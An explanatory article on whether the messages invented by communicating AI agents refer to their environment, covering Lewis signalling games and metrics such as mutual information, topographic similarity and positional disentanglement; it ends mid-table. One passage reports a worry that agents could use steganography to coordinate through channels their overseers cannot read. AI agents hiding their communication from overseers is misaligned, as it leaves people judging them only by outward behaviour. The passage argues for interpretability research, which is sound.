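# Grounding in emergent language: whether the messages agents invent refer to their environment

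## What does it mean for an invented message to refer to the world?

Emergent language is a code that artificial agents develop during training, without being taught it, because it helps them with a task. Researchers study these codes partly because they might reveal something about the origins of human language, and partly in the hope of building machines that can coordinate with one another and with people. Much of the interest is in *grounding*, a stable connection between a message and something in the agents' environment, such as the colour of an object or the position of a goal. Agents can score well on a task using a code even when it is unclear what, if anything, its messages refer to.

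Simulations of this kind go back decades, but most of the literature is more recent. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) counted 181 relevant publications up to June 2024. Five date from 2006 to 2016, and the number per year peaked at 41 in 2020.

### Agents, a task and a channel

Most of the experiments have the same structure. The *environment state* is the full description of the agents' world at one moment, including where every object and agent is and which object is the goal. Each agent receives an *observation*, which usually shows only part of the state, and picks an *action* from a fixed set. One agent, the *sender*, can also send a message to another, the *receiver*, which acts on it. In the basic version, both get the same reward when the task goes well, so neither gains by misleading the other.

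The message consists of symbols from a fixed alphabet. In *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) consider the communication emergent because no symbol has a meaning or a rule of use before play begins. The agents learn through reinforcement learning. They attempt the task many times, and an algorithm adjusts their neural networks so that choices followed by reward become more likely.

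Some researchers let the agents exchange continuous numbers instead of symbols, so a detailed error signal can flow back from receiver to sender. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that this in effect fuses the two networks into one large one. With discrete symbols, each agent has to treat the other as part of its surroundings, much as people do.

### Two doors and two signals

The simplest example is the signalling game of the philosopher David Lewis, whose book *Convention* (1969) analysed how people come to share an arbitrary rule. A sender observes the state of the world, and a receiver, who cannot see it, has to act in a way that suits it. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) compares the game with other coordination problems, such as two dancers who need one to step forward while the other steps back. The players' interests coincide completely, and their only difficulty is coordinating their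 actions.

Suppose food lies behind the left door or the right door, with equal chance. The sender sees where it is and sends A or B. The receiver sees only the letter and opens a door. If the two could talk beforehand, they might agree that A goes with left and B with right, or the opposite. The receiver would find the food every time with either code, and nothing about doors, food or letters favours one over the other. The choice of code is therefore a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes conventions as "up to us", settled by neither human nature nor the non-human world.

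*Learning to signal* (Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, 2009) analyses this game when the players can't talk to each other and learn only whether they won. The learning rule is simple enough to carry out with urns and balls. The sender has one urn for each door, and each urn starts with one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver has one urn for each letter, and each starts with one ball marked "left" and one marked "right". To choose, a player draws a ball at random from the relevant urn and returns it. After a win, each player adds another ball of the kind just drawn to that urn, and after a loss the urns stay the same.

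Suppose the food is on the right, the sender happens to draw A, and the receiver happens to open the right-hand door. Because they win, the sender's urn for the right-hand door now holds two As and one B, and the receiver's urn for A holds two balls marked "right" and one marked "left". The next time the food is on the right, the pair will find it with probability 11/18, up from 1/2. When the food is on the left, the sender still draws A and B equally often, but A now leads to the food only one time in three, because the receiver tends to open the right-hand door when it gets A. B still works one time in two, so it will collect more of the rewards on the left, and the two letters have begun to be associated with different doors.

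Argiento and colleagues proved that with probability 1 the share of winning rounds tends to 100 percent, and that the pair ends up in one of the two perfect codes, each with probability 1/2. This was not a foregone conclusion. The game also has "babbling" equilibria, in which the sender picks letters without regard to the door and the receiver picks doors without regard to the letter. Such a pair wins half its rounds, and neither player can do better by changing alone. To see why learning does not get stuck there, let x(left, A) be the fraction of all the sender's balls that are As in the left-door urn, and so on for the other three kinds, and define

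Q = x(left, A) · x(right, B) − x(left, B) · x(right, A).

Q is zero when the sender's letters are independent of the door. After the single win described above, Q is −1/25, a slight lean towards "A for right". The proof shows that, except at the two perfect codes, the expected change in the urns always pushes a nonzero Q further from zero.

The guarantee holds only for this small game. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, applied the same rule to games with any number of states and signals. The expected payoff still rises and converges, but the code may settle into using one signal for several states, or several signals for one state. Reward alone can therefore create a convention where none existed, but the convention may remain permanently flawed.

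### Referential and reconstruction games

Most work with neural networks uses one of two games derived from Lewis's. In a *referential game*, the sender sees an item, such as a photograph, and the receiver must pick it out from several candidates. In a *reconstruction game*, the receiver gets no candidates and must rebuild the item from the message alone. Peters and colleagues treat the candidate set as the key difference between the games, and note that early papers often used the two names interchangeably.

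In a referential game, a message need only separate the target from the distractors, so if one picture is always darker than the other, a message about darkness is enough. A message in a reconstruction game has to carry whatever information the score depends on. The designer of a referential game also chooses whether the sender sees the distractors, and whether the receiver gets the sender's exact item or a similar one, such as another photograph of a dog. These choices determine which shortcuts the agents can use.

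### Counting the information in a message

Information theory gives a way to say how closely messages and states go together. The *entropy* of a variable is the average number of bits needed to learn its value:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x).

For two equally likely doors this is one bit. *Mutual information* is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you about another. For states S and messages M, Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, writes it as

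I(S; M) = Σ P(s, m) log₂ [P(s | m) / P(s)],

where the sum runs over every pairing of a state with a message.

A half-trained sender might send A on 90 percent of the rounds with food on the left and B on 90 percent of the rounds with food on the right. Someone who hears A can then raise the probability of "left" from 0.5 to 0.9. The formula gives 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit for a perfect code and 0 for babbling. The result is still 0.53 if the sender swaps the two letters throughout, because mutual information measures how much an observer could learn from the messages, regardless of which message goes with which state.

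Freeborn distinguishes the information a signal carries about the state from the information it carries about the receiver's act. In the settled two-door game, both amounts are exactly one bit because each state has one suitable act. Measuring them therefore can't show whether a message is *indicative* ("the food is on the left") or *imperative* ("open the left door").

### From Harnad's dictionary to "grounded" codes

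The word "grounding" came into artificial intelligence through an older problem, which Harnad (1990) described in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. It concerns programs that manipulate symbols according to rules based only on the symbols' shape. Harnad asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Looking up a string of characters leads only to more strings, never to anything outside the dictionary. People can interpret the symbols in such a program, but that meaning is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". The symbol grounding problem is how symbols could have meaning for the system itself.

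Harnad's own proposal ties elementary symbols to perception. The system would store sensory images of horses, which let it tell one horse from another, and learn a detector for the features that all horses share and mules lack. The word "horse" would name whatever activates the detector, and more complex symbols would build on such words. Harnad considered neural networks a natural candidate for learning the detectors.

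Agents that invent a language seem well placed to ground it, because their messages respond to observations, their reward depends on the state of the environment, and no designer assigns the meanings. In *Machines of Meaning*, Nunes and Antunes (2024) contrast such agents with Shakey, a robot of the early 1970s that had sensors, moved about and planned its actions, but whose programmers specified by hand what each symbol stood for. They define grounding as a process in which an agent updates its model of the world by experiencing the contexts where a symbol is relevant to the agent's own goals.

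Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, object that Harnad's solution links one representation inside the system to another and leaves open how the sensory representation connects to the world. They identify five notions of grounding in use. Referential grounding connects a representation to a thing in the world, sensorimotor grounding connects it to sensory and motor representations, relational grounding to other words, and epistemic grounding to a stored body of facts. In communicative grounding, two speakers work towards a shared understanding of what one of them said. They hold that referential grounding is the notion that bears on intrinsic meaning. It is also the closest of the five to the question of what an invented message refers to.

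Researchers on emergent language mostly use "grounding" more loosely. Peters and colleagues call a language grounded when it is "deeply intertwined with the environment", as when its words are closely tied to the objects agents meet there and to concepts about those objects. They allow that agents could ground a code in concepts of their own, unlike those of any human language, but concede that this is hard to measure usefully because the available comparisons start from concepts people already have.

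Gauthier and Mordatch (2016) propose an earlier and more permissive standard in *A Paradigm for Situated and Goal-Driven Language Learning*. Their agents act in a physical or virtual world with non-linguistic goals, such as reaching a location, and an agent "understands" language only when it uses language productively to reach such goals. Success at the task is the only test, so a code that works well would pass even if it tracks something no person would think to name. The same code would probably fail if grounding were measured against human concepts.

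### Four claims under one word

Much of the confusion goes away once "the messages are grounded" is split into the separate claims that people make with it:

- Correlation: the messages vary with the environment state. The usual evidence is *positive signalling*, which means that the sender's messages depend on what it observes or intends.
- Use: the receiver exploits that correlation. This requires *positive listening*, which means that the receiver's beliefs or behaviour change with the message it gets.
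- Familiar features: whatever the messages correlate with is something people also recognise, such as a colour, a kind of object or a direction.
- Legibility: an outsider can work out which messages go with which features.

The settled two-door game meets all four claims, since doors are familiar and an observer can work out the code by watching a few rounds. In general, though, a code can meet some of the claims without meeting the others. A sender can emit highly informative messages to a receiver that ignores them, as Lazaridou and Baroni warn. A code for the brightness of one patch of an image matches no ordinary word, but anybody who thought to check that patch could read it. And a code might be about familiar things like colours and shapes but remain unreadable, because nobody knows where one "word" ends and the next begins, or whether a symbol keeps its meaning across contexts.

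Lazaridou and Baroni describe a case that has correlation and use but lacks the other two. In a referential game from 2017, the sender saw two photographs of different kinds of object, one of them marked as the target, and sent a single symbol to a receiver that had to point to the target. The agents did well, but in 2018 Bouchacourt and Baroni trained agents on the same game and found that they did nearly as well when tested on blobs of random noise. The receiver had no other way of knowing which image was the target, so the symbols must have correlated with the images and the receiver must have used them. But noise contains no dogs or cars, so the symbols were not names for kinds of object. Lazaridou and Baroni suggest that the agents "probably" compared shallow visual properties of the two images, such as average pixel intensity, which could take as few as two symbols. This is a guess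 about the kind of feature the agents used, and it doesn't establish what each symbol meant.

Correlation and use can also diverge when sender and receiver both use messages systematically but divide them into different units. Freeborn discusses a game with four states, such as a professor's choice of a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit or a blue suit. One sender's signal distinguishes dresses from suits, and another's distinguishes red from blue. Someone who studied only the senders would list four words, but the standard receiver learns a separate response to each pair of signals. It has nothing that corresponds to "red", and if it loses the information from one signal, it also loses the information from the other. A translation based on the senders alone can therefore credit the receiver with words it does not have. Freeborn's remedy is to change the receiver. One new model learns from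 each signal separately, another learns from both the single signals and their combinations, and both keep the partial information when one signal is lost. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) addresses a related doubt about whether agents that communicate across separate environments share the meanings of their signals at all.

### Why outsiders want to read the code

Legible messages are useful to people, although legibility doesn't affect the agents' score. In *Generalizing Emergent Communication*, Unger and Bruni (2020) trained one agent to guide another through small grid worlds. They mention two benefits of legibility. Agents that have to transmit whatever the task requires are in effect explaining themselves, so a person who knows the code can listen in. A person can also replace one of the agents and give commands or ask for clarification.

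Unger and Bruni's other reason is a worry about a "sinister future scenario" in which people inadvertently allow agents to use steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. If agents can coordinate through a channel that nobody else can read, their overseers can judge them only by their outward behaviour. Unger and Bruni therefore call for a discipline of "artificial language processing", a counterpart to the computer processing of human language. They consider it crucial for understanding artificial intelligence and for maintaining value alignment, which means keeping the aims of such systems in line with human values. No agent in their experiments hid anything, but they still struggled to analyse what the messages meant in all but the simplest environments.

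Progress since then has been modest. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) still says that researchers have not extensively studied how to interpret agents' messages, and argues for automated tools. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) suggests fitting the method to the size of the environment. In a minimal world, mutual information and experiments that corrupt or silence messages should be enough. In a more complex one, a large language model could look at examples of behaviour paired with environment states and describe the code in plain words. At the largest scale, a dedicated model could train on the agents' messages together with human text and translate between them. Both of the larger schemes depend on the claim about familiar features, because an English description is limited by the words English has for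 whatever the agents are tracking.

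## How can one measure whether symbols match properties of the environment?

Of the four claims, correlation is the easiest to test. The analyst lets the trained agents play a few thousand rounds, records each message next to the properties of the item that the sender saw ("red", "circle"), and looks for a pattern. At least half a dozen metrics can quantify that pattern, but they often give conflicting results for the same code because each defines a pattern differently. They also don't measure the causal influence of messages on the receiver's behaviour, which requires other methods.

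### Information about one feature at a time

Take four equally likely objects: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. The sender sends A for anything red and B for anything blue. The mutual information between the message M and a feature F can also be written as a drop in entropy:

I(M; F) = H(F) − H(F | M),

where H(F | M) is the average entropy left over after hearing the message. Colour starts at one bit and nothing is left over, so the code carries 1 bit about colour. Shape also starts at one bit, but half of the A objects are circles and half are squares. The whole bit is left over, and the code carries 0 bits about shape.

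Now suppose there are ten objects: 4 red circles, 1 red square, 1 blue circle and 4 blue squares. The sender does what it did before, but someone who hears A can now guess "circle" and be right four times out of five. The remaining entropy of shape is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits, so the code seems to carry about 0.28 bits about shape. It still doesn't encode shape, and the 0.28 bits appear only because color and shape happen to be correlated in this set of objects.

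The remedy is to hold colour fixed and measure the information about shape within each colour:

I(M; shape | colour) = Σ P(c) · I(M; shape | colour = c).

All five red objects get the message A, so among red objects the message doesn't distinguish the square from the circles. The same goes for B and the blue objects. Both terms are zero, and so is their sum. If we hold shape fixed instead, the message separates the four red circles from the blue one, and 0.72 bits about colour remain. This asymmetry shows that the code is about colour.

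This only works if colour and shape are not perfectly correlated. If every red object were a circle and every blue one a square, both conditional figures would be zero, and no statistic from those ten objects could separate "red" from "circle". The experimenter would have to show the sender a red square. The colours must also have been recorded. An analyst who had recorded only shapes would find 0.28 bits about shape and could not check whether colour accounted for them.

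In real data, attributes often occur together. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) compares agents' symbols with 40 yes-or-no attributes that people had assigned to pictures of faces, including hair colour, facial hair and age. The symbols corresponded to "broad bundles of correlated properties". Counting how often a symbol and an attribute occur together can't show whether the symbol corresponds to the whole bundle or to just one attribute that tends to occur with the others.

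Averaging over runs can also hide which features the messages describe. In *Focus on What's Informative and Ignore What's not*, Dessí, Crepaldi and colleagues (2019) gave two agents a referential game with objects that had five features, each with four equally likely values. A message could carry at most 2 bits about a feature. In each run, messages carried a lot of information about three features and little about the other two, and the choice of three was arbitrary. The agents still picked the right object 98.6 percent of the time. Averaged over 1,000 runs, messages carried about 0.6 bits about every feature, so the average didn't show that each run favored three of them.

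Dessí and colleagues then made one feature take the same value in 75 percent of objects, so that it rarely helped to tell the target from the distractor. Information about that feature fell to 0.07 bits out of a possible 1.15, while the average for each of the others rose to between 0.76 and 0.84. So a low value may only mean that the feature wasn't worth mentioning in that game.

Mutual information can be high for different reasons. A sender that gives every object its own arbitrary name conveys full information about every feature, as does a code with one symbol per feature value. Mutual information is also high by chance if most messages occur only once or twice in the record, because a rare message seems to predict whatever came with it. *CtD* (2026) uses a version adjusted for chance agreement.

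### Purity

Purity measures how well symbols sort items into categories that people already have. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, applied it to a game with photographs of 463 kinds of object, from 20 broader categories such as weapons and mammals. For each kind of object, they found the symbol that the sender used most often when that object was the target. Objects with the same symbol form a cluster. The purity is the share of objects that belong to the commonest category in their own cluster:

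purity = (1/N) Σₖ maxⱼ |Cₖ ∩ Lⱼ|,

where N is the number of objects, Cₖ is the set of objects in cluster k, and Lⱼ is the set of objects in category j.

In the ten-object world, the colour code has a purity of 100 percent if the categories are colours. If the categories are shapes, its purity is still 80 percent, because four of the five A objects are circles and four of the five B objects are squares. Assigning the same letters at random would give 64 percent on average. A comparison with chance is therefore essential, but it doesn't solve the problem of correlated features, since the colour code still scores well above chance on shape.

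Purity also depends on how many symbols the sender uses. If every object has its own symbol, purity is automatically 100 percent. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore compared each score with the purity expected if the symbols were reassigned at random. A sender that used 58 symbols had a purity of 46 percent, 27 points above chance. Senders that used only two symbols had a purity of 19 to 21 percent, 15 points above chance. Their scores could not be high, because at most two of the 20 categories can be the most common in a cluster when there are only two clusters. On inspection, the two symbols seemed to roughly separate living from non-living things. Even a sender that separated them perfectly would have had low purity, because "living" wasn't one of the 20 categories.

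Purity above chance does not show that the symbols name the categories. Agents could also play this game with random noise, and mammals share many low-level visual properties, so the symbols may refer to those properties instead.

### Comparing distances

The next two measures ignore individual symbols and compare patterns of similarity. *Representational similarity analysis* comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain activity with computer models. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, used it to compare the image data that goes into an agent with the agent's internal representation, the list of numbers that its network computes from the image. The procedure has three steps:

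1. Take N images and write down two representations of each one, such as the input and the sender's internal version.
2. Within each set, compute how similar every image is to every other image. This gives two lists of similarities, one entry per pair.
3. Compute the Spearman correlation between the lists, which compares their rank orders: ρ(s₁, s₂).

Step 3 never compares the two representations directly, so they can have different lengths and units. A score near 1 means that pairs that are similar in one set are also similar in the other. Bouchacourt and Baroni found that the sender's and receiver's representations can match each other closely while neither matches the input well.

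The weakness of this method, as Peters and colleagues point out, is that it applies to a stage before the message. An agent may represent much that it never communicates. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018) trained agents on computer-generated scenes with a single object. In one version of the game, the messages described mainly colour, but a simple classifier could read the object's position from the sender's internal representation with 86 percent accuracy, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

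*Topographic similarity* applies the same procedure to the messages themselves, as *The Grammar of Emergent Languages* (2020) notes. The idea is that similar things should get similar messages:

topsim = ρ(d_meaning(i, j), d_message(i, j)), over all pairs of items i and j.

The distance between two meanings is often the number of attributes on which they differ. The distance between two messages is usually the edit distance, the smallest number of symbols one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one message into the other.

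A two-letter code for the four equally likely objects could use the first letter for colour (A or B) and the second for shape (X or Y). The red circle is then AX, the red square AY, the blue circle BX and the blue square BY. Message distances equal meaning distances for all six pairs, so topsim is 1. Swapping the messages of the two blue objects makes the blue circle BY and the blue square BX. A receiver that knows the new code can still identify every object, but topsim drops to −0.5. X now means circle for red objects and square for blue ones, Y means the reverse, and the second letter alone carries zero bits about colour or shape.

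Trained agents often have low topsim scores. When Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues gave their agents objects as lists of attributes, topsim was between 0.13 and 0.26, although the agents succeeded in 92 to 98.5 percent of training rounds. Untrained agents, which did no better than chance at the game, also gave somewhat similar messages to similar objects, because a neural network tends to respond to similar inputs in similar ways. A positive topsim is therefore weak evidence that communication created the structure, and a trained agent's score should be compared with that of untrained agents rather than with zero.

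A topsim near zero can be just as misleading. In another of the games with computer-generated scenes, the agents used five messages that sorted the objects perfectly by colour. Their topsim was 0.06, because the meaning distances also included shape, location and floor colour, which the messages did not encode.

### One symbol, one attribute

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, thought topsim too vague about the kind of structure it detects, and proposed two stricter measures. *Positional disentanglement* tests whether each position in a message is about a single attribute, as in "yellow triangle", where the first word gives the colour and the second the shape. For each position j, one computes the mutual information between the symbol sⱼ and every attribute, takes the highest value and the second highest, and divides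 the difference by the entropy of the position:

posdis = (1/L) Σⱼ [I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂)] / H(sⱼ).

L is the length of the message, and a₁ and a₂ are the best and second-best attributes for position j. *Bag-of-symbols disentanglement* is for codes where order doesn't matter, as in "cats and dogs" and "dogs and cats". It has the same form, but it uses the number of times nⱼ that symbol j occurs in the message and averages over the V symbols of the vocabulary:

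bosdis = (1/V) Σⱼ [I(nⱼ; a₁) − I(nⱼ; a₂)] / H(nⱼ).

The small codes from above show how far the measures can diverge:

| Code for the four objects | Bits about colour | Bits about shape | Topsim | Posdis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One letter, for colour | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two letters, for colour and shape | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, with the blue objects swapped | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The first code has a perfect posdis even though it doesn't encode shape, because posdis is reduced only when a position carries information about two attributes. In the ten-object world, the same sender's posdis would fall to 0.72.

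Chaabouni and colleagues made a similar point with three miniature languages. In one, the first two symbols jointly give one attribute and the third gives the other. This language has a posdis of 1 but a bosdis of 0.42. In another, each symbol belongs to one attribute value but the order varies, so posdis is 0.43 and bosdis is 1. Topsim is about the same for both, at 0.82 and 0.75.

The same measure name can refer to different formulas in different papers. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) divides by the highest mutual information instead of the entropy. A position that carries a hundredth of a bit about colour and nothing about anything else would score almost 1 with this version but near zero with the original, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

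In the experiments of Chaabouni and colleagues, a high posdis predicted accuracy on new objects better than a high topsim did. The receiver had to reconstruct objects with combinations of attributes that had not appeared in training. Of the languages with a posdis above 0.5, 90 percent reached more than 80 percent accuracy on these objects, compared with 11 percent of the languages with a topsim above 0.5.

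A low posdis predicts very little about how well a language generalises. Among languages with more than 98 percent accuracy on new objects, posdis ranged from 0.02 to 0.72. One language with a posdis of 0.70 used three positions for two attributes. The third position mostly encoded the first attribute, and the second position mostly encoded the second. The first position carried some information about both and resolved cases that the other two left ambiguous. Another language generalised equally well with a posdis of 0.05, and all its positions encoded both attributes to a similar degree.

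Some codes follow strict rules and still score low on measures of compositionality. Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020), in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, wrote nine codes by hand and scored them on seven measures. In one code, colours and shapes are numbered, and the first symbol gives the difference between the two numbers while the second gives their sum. In another, a symbol stands for "box", and circles are "not box". Most of the measures, including topsim, posdis and bosdis, detected compositionality in only the simplest of the codes that depart from one symbol per attribute.

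The exception was *tree reconstruction error*. It starts from the known make-up of each object, searches for the best representation of each concept along with a rule for combining them, and measures how far the results are from the real messages. It gave good scores to all the rule-governed codes, but the scores depend on which combination rules the analyst allows. Korbak and colleagues found that even random codes got good scores with a very flexible rule.

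Human languages would also score poorly on these measures. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) notes that synonyms and free word order can lower topsim, because they give similar meanings dissimilar forms. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025) deals with fusion, where one piece of a word expresses several things, like the English "-s" in "she walks". To account for fusion, it merges pairs of attributes, recomputes topsim for every merger and keeps the highest result.

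*Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) contains a dictionary extracted from one emergent code. In it, "8" and "17 17 17" stand for the same attribute value, and "20 20" stands for the values of two attributes together.

### Aligning symbols with concepts

Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018), in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, treated the problem as translation. Their sender sees a goal, such as collecting two yellow blocks, and describes it to a receiver that moves around a five-by-five grid. The task consists of known concepts ("two", "yellow") and the message consists of unknown symbols, with no record of which symbol goes with which concept.

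Bogin and colleagues matched symbols to concepts using IBM model 1, a method from early machine translation. It starts by treating every symbol in a message as equally likely to go with every concept in the task. If symbol 7 often appears with "yellow" across many tasks but only sometimes with "two", the model gives more weight to the link between 7 and "yellow". This makes it more likely that the other symbols in those messages go with the other concepts. The model repeats these updates until the weights settle. Bogin and colleagues collected 1,000 rounds per agent pair and ran the model in both directions to get the probability of a symbol given a concept, p(v | c), and of a concept given a symbol, p(c | v).

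For each concept c, let v_c be the symbol with the highest p(c | v). The *context-independence* score is the average over all concepts in the set C:

CI = (1/|C|) Σ p(v_c | c) · p(c | v_c).

It equals 1 if each concept has one symbol and that symbol serves no other concept. One of the codes that emerged scored 0.74. These were its most common messages for collecting blocks:

| Colour of the blocks | One block | Two blocks | Three blocks |
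|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 7, 6 | 7, 0 | 7, 3 |
| Red | 2, 6 | 2, 0 | 2, 3 |
| Maroon | 4, 6 | 4, 0 | 4, 3 |
| Grey | 5, 6 | 5, 0 | 1 |
| Blue | 8, 6 | 8 | 9 |

Most of the language is easy to read, with symbol 7 meaning yellow and symbol 6 meaning one, but exceptions lower the score. Symbol 8 always means blue, so p(blue | 8) is high, but the agents use 9 for three blue blocks, which lowers p(8 | blue).

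A sender that chose symbols at random scored between 0.01 and 0.03. A baseline that gave each task its own fixed but arbitrary string scored only 0.09 to 0.17, even though its messages were unambiguous. The agents trained with the new method scored between 0.29 and 0.62 in the same settings. Bogin and colleagues warn that the score depends on the size of the vocabulary and the number of concepts, so it's only fair to compare codes that match in both. Korbak and colleagues observe that two synonyms for one concept lower the score even if each always has the same meaning.

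### Searching for fixed patterns

All these measures give a number, and a number is not a dictionary. The algorithm in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, from January 2026, produces a list of rules instead. It has four steps:

1. Choose a property, such as the first shape in the picture, and group the messages by its value.
2. Within each group, find the positions where every message has the same symbol.
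3. If several positions consistently vary together, treat them as one combined pattern.
4. Discard positions that have the same symbol in all groups, since they can't distinguish anything.

The properties include "hyperattributes", which the analyst derives from basic attributes. For pictures of two shapes in a spatial relation, the basic attributes are the first shape, the second shape and the relation (right, top, top-right or top-left). The hyperattributes record whether each shape is filled, whether both are filled or both empty, and whether the relation is diagonal.

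The agents weren't good at this game. Accuracy was between 24 and 36 percent, depending on how the network processed the image, and topsim was between 0.13 and 0.24. ASRD found six to ten rules per sender. One set of senders used messages with ten positions, but seven of these never changed, so only three could carry information. If both shapes were empty circles, the first of the three was always 12. If both were filled but different, all three were 10, so the message conveyed that both shapes were filled but not which was which.

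No rule involved the spatial relation, and the paper concludes that no message conveyed it. This is plausible for these senders, because their networks averaged over the whole image, which lost much of the detail about where things were. But step 2 accepts only symbols that are the same throughout a group. A symbol that went with "right" in 90 percent of cases would carry information about the relation and still produce no rule. Measuring the mutual information between the symbols and the relation would have detected such a symbol.

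Natural images gave almost the opposite result. They showed people, animals and round objects such as pizzas and wheels, and the analysis used 18 attributes, including age, colour and position. Accuracy was around 95 percent, but topsim was practically zero. ASRD found between 12 and 25 rules per sender. For one sender, each rule linked a combination of symbols to a single attribute value, such as "skateboarding". The paper takes this as a sign that the code is holistic, meaning that a message can't be broken into meaningful parts. The results are equally compatible with a code whose parts regularly refer to visual properties missing from the list of attributes.

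### Grounding without compositionality, and the reverse

Topsim, posdis and bosdis measure *compositionality*, the extent to which a message's meaning follows from the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. Grounding is whether messages connect to the environment at all. Peters and colleagues separate the two in their survey. They list purity and representational similarity under grounding, and mutual information and context independence under a third category, consistency.

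A code can be grounded without being compositional. If the four objects are named K, L, M and N, each name identifies its object perfectly but has no parts. The reverse is also possible. If a sender flipped two coins in private and reported each result with its own letter, the messages would be fully compositional but have nothing to do with the environment.

Compositionality and grounding are easy to confuse because the usual measures of compositionality compare messages with attributes of the environment. *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), on agents that forage for food together, describes high topsim as the mark of a "structured and grounded" protocol. A high score is evidence of both structure and grounding if it exceeds the score of untrained agents, but a low score is not evidence against grounding, as the example of five messages for five colours shows.

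It is also unclear how much structure a code needs to count as compositional. *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020) calls the standard definition "so general as to be vacuous", because even very opaque codes satisfy it. It uses the narrower term "naïve compositionality" for codes in which each symbol denotes its own part of the input independently of the other symbols. Posdis reaches its maximum for these codes.

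Compositionality matters more for the fourth claim, legibility. With two attributes of 100 values each, an outsider has to learn 200 entries for a code with one symbol per value, but 10,000 for a code with an arbitrary name for each combination. Chaabouni and colleagues trained new neural-network receivers on existing codes of this size and found that they learned codes with higher posdis faster, with a correlation of 0.87 for receivers of the original design.

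### The list of candidate properties

Every measure of correspondence above requires someone to specify in advance what the messages might be about. Mutual information requires features, purity requires categories, context independence requires concepts, and ASRD requires attributes and hyperattributes. Peters and colleagues call this reliance on an outside source of correct labels a significant limitation of grounding measures. Representational similarity analysis has a similar limitation, because someone must choose the representation that serves as the standard.

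A code looks meaningless if it refers to a property the analyst hasn't listed. In the code with the swapped blue objects, the second letter carries no information about colour alone or shape alone, so an analyst who tested only those two attributes might well dismiss it as noise. But the same letter carries a full bit about a third property, "is either a red circle or a blue square". Likewise, ASRD could interpret 10-10-10 only because someone had included "both shapes are filled" in the list.

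The list of candidate properties can't include everything. Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues remark that objects can be "conceptualized in indefinitely many ways", and with enough candidates some will match by chance. People also tend to list the properties they notice, which builds the third claim, about familiar features, into the test for the first.

One can detect that a list of features leaves out some of the information in the messages without knowing what that information is. If a sender always gives the same message for the same item, the entropy of its messages is the total information they carry about the items. One can compare this total with the part that the listed features account for. In the first experiment by Dessí and colleagues, the messages had an entropy of 5.46 bits. The five features were independent, so one can add up the information about each, which gives about 3.0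 bits. If the sender was consistent, the other 2.4 bits must concern combinations of features, because the items had no other features to describe.

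## How can one tell whether the receiver uses what a message says?

A message can be fully informative without affecting what the receiver does. Suppose the receiver in the two-door game can see the food through a window. The sender still sends A when the food is on the left and B when it is on the right, so the letters carry one bit about the state. The receiver always opens the correct door, but it would do the same if the letters were random. A record of this game looks exactly like a record of one in which the receiver depends on the sender. To tell the two games apart, one has to change something in the game and see whether the receiver acts differently.

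### Signalling and listening

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, gave positive signalling and positive listening formal definitions. Signalling requires only a statistical dependence between an agent's messages and its observations or actions. Listening requires at least one message m for which

‖π(o, 0) − π(o, m)‖ > 0.

Here π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions given an observation o and a message. The 0 stands for an empty message, and the bars denote the distance between the two expected courses of behaviour.

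Lowe and colleagues call these definitions "very loose", since most agents with a channel will meet them to some degree. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) proposes a stricter version that counts how many alternative messages would have changed the receiver's action. A receiver that reacts the same way to every symbol except silence passes the original test, but its count is only one.

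### Informative messages that receivers ignored

Lowe and colleagues showed that signalling can appear even when nobody listens and the sender therefore gains nothing from it. They trained pairs of agents on matrix games, in which each agent picks an action and a table gives both agents' rewards for every combination. Both agents could see all the rewards, and before acting they took turns to send each other one symbol. The agents had two, four or eight actions each, and four, six or ten symbols. Their interests overlapped only in part, but each could benefit from knowing what the other was about to do.

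When the rewards were the same in every round, the agents didn't learn to communicate. Lowe and colleagues then drew new rewards at random for each round, which made the other agent's action harder to predict, and the messages became informative. With two actions, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action was about 0.2, compared with 0.001 for random messages. (These figures use natural logarithms, so a message that perfectly announced one of two equally likely actions would score 0.69.) In an example that Lowe and colleagues plotted, one agent clearly signalled its next action.

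But the messages had almost no effect. When Lowe and colleagues changed the message and kept the rest of the game the same, the other agent's choice stayed practically the same in 89 percent of the two-action games and in 99.9 percent of the eight-action games. They also trained new agents whose messages were all replaced with random symbols on the way to the other agent. Nothing an agent sent could now make any difference, yet its messages were about as informative as before:

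| Mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
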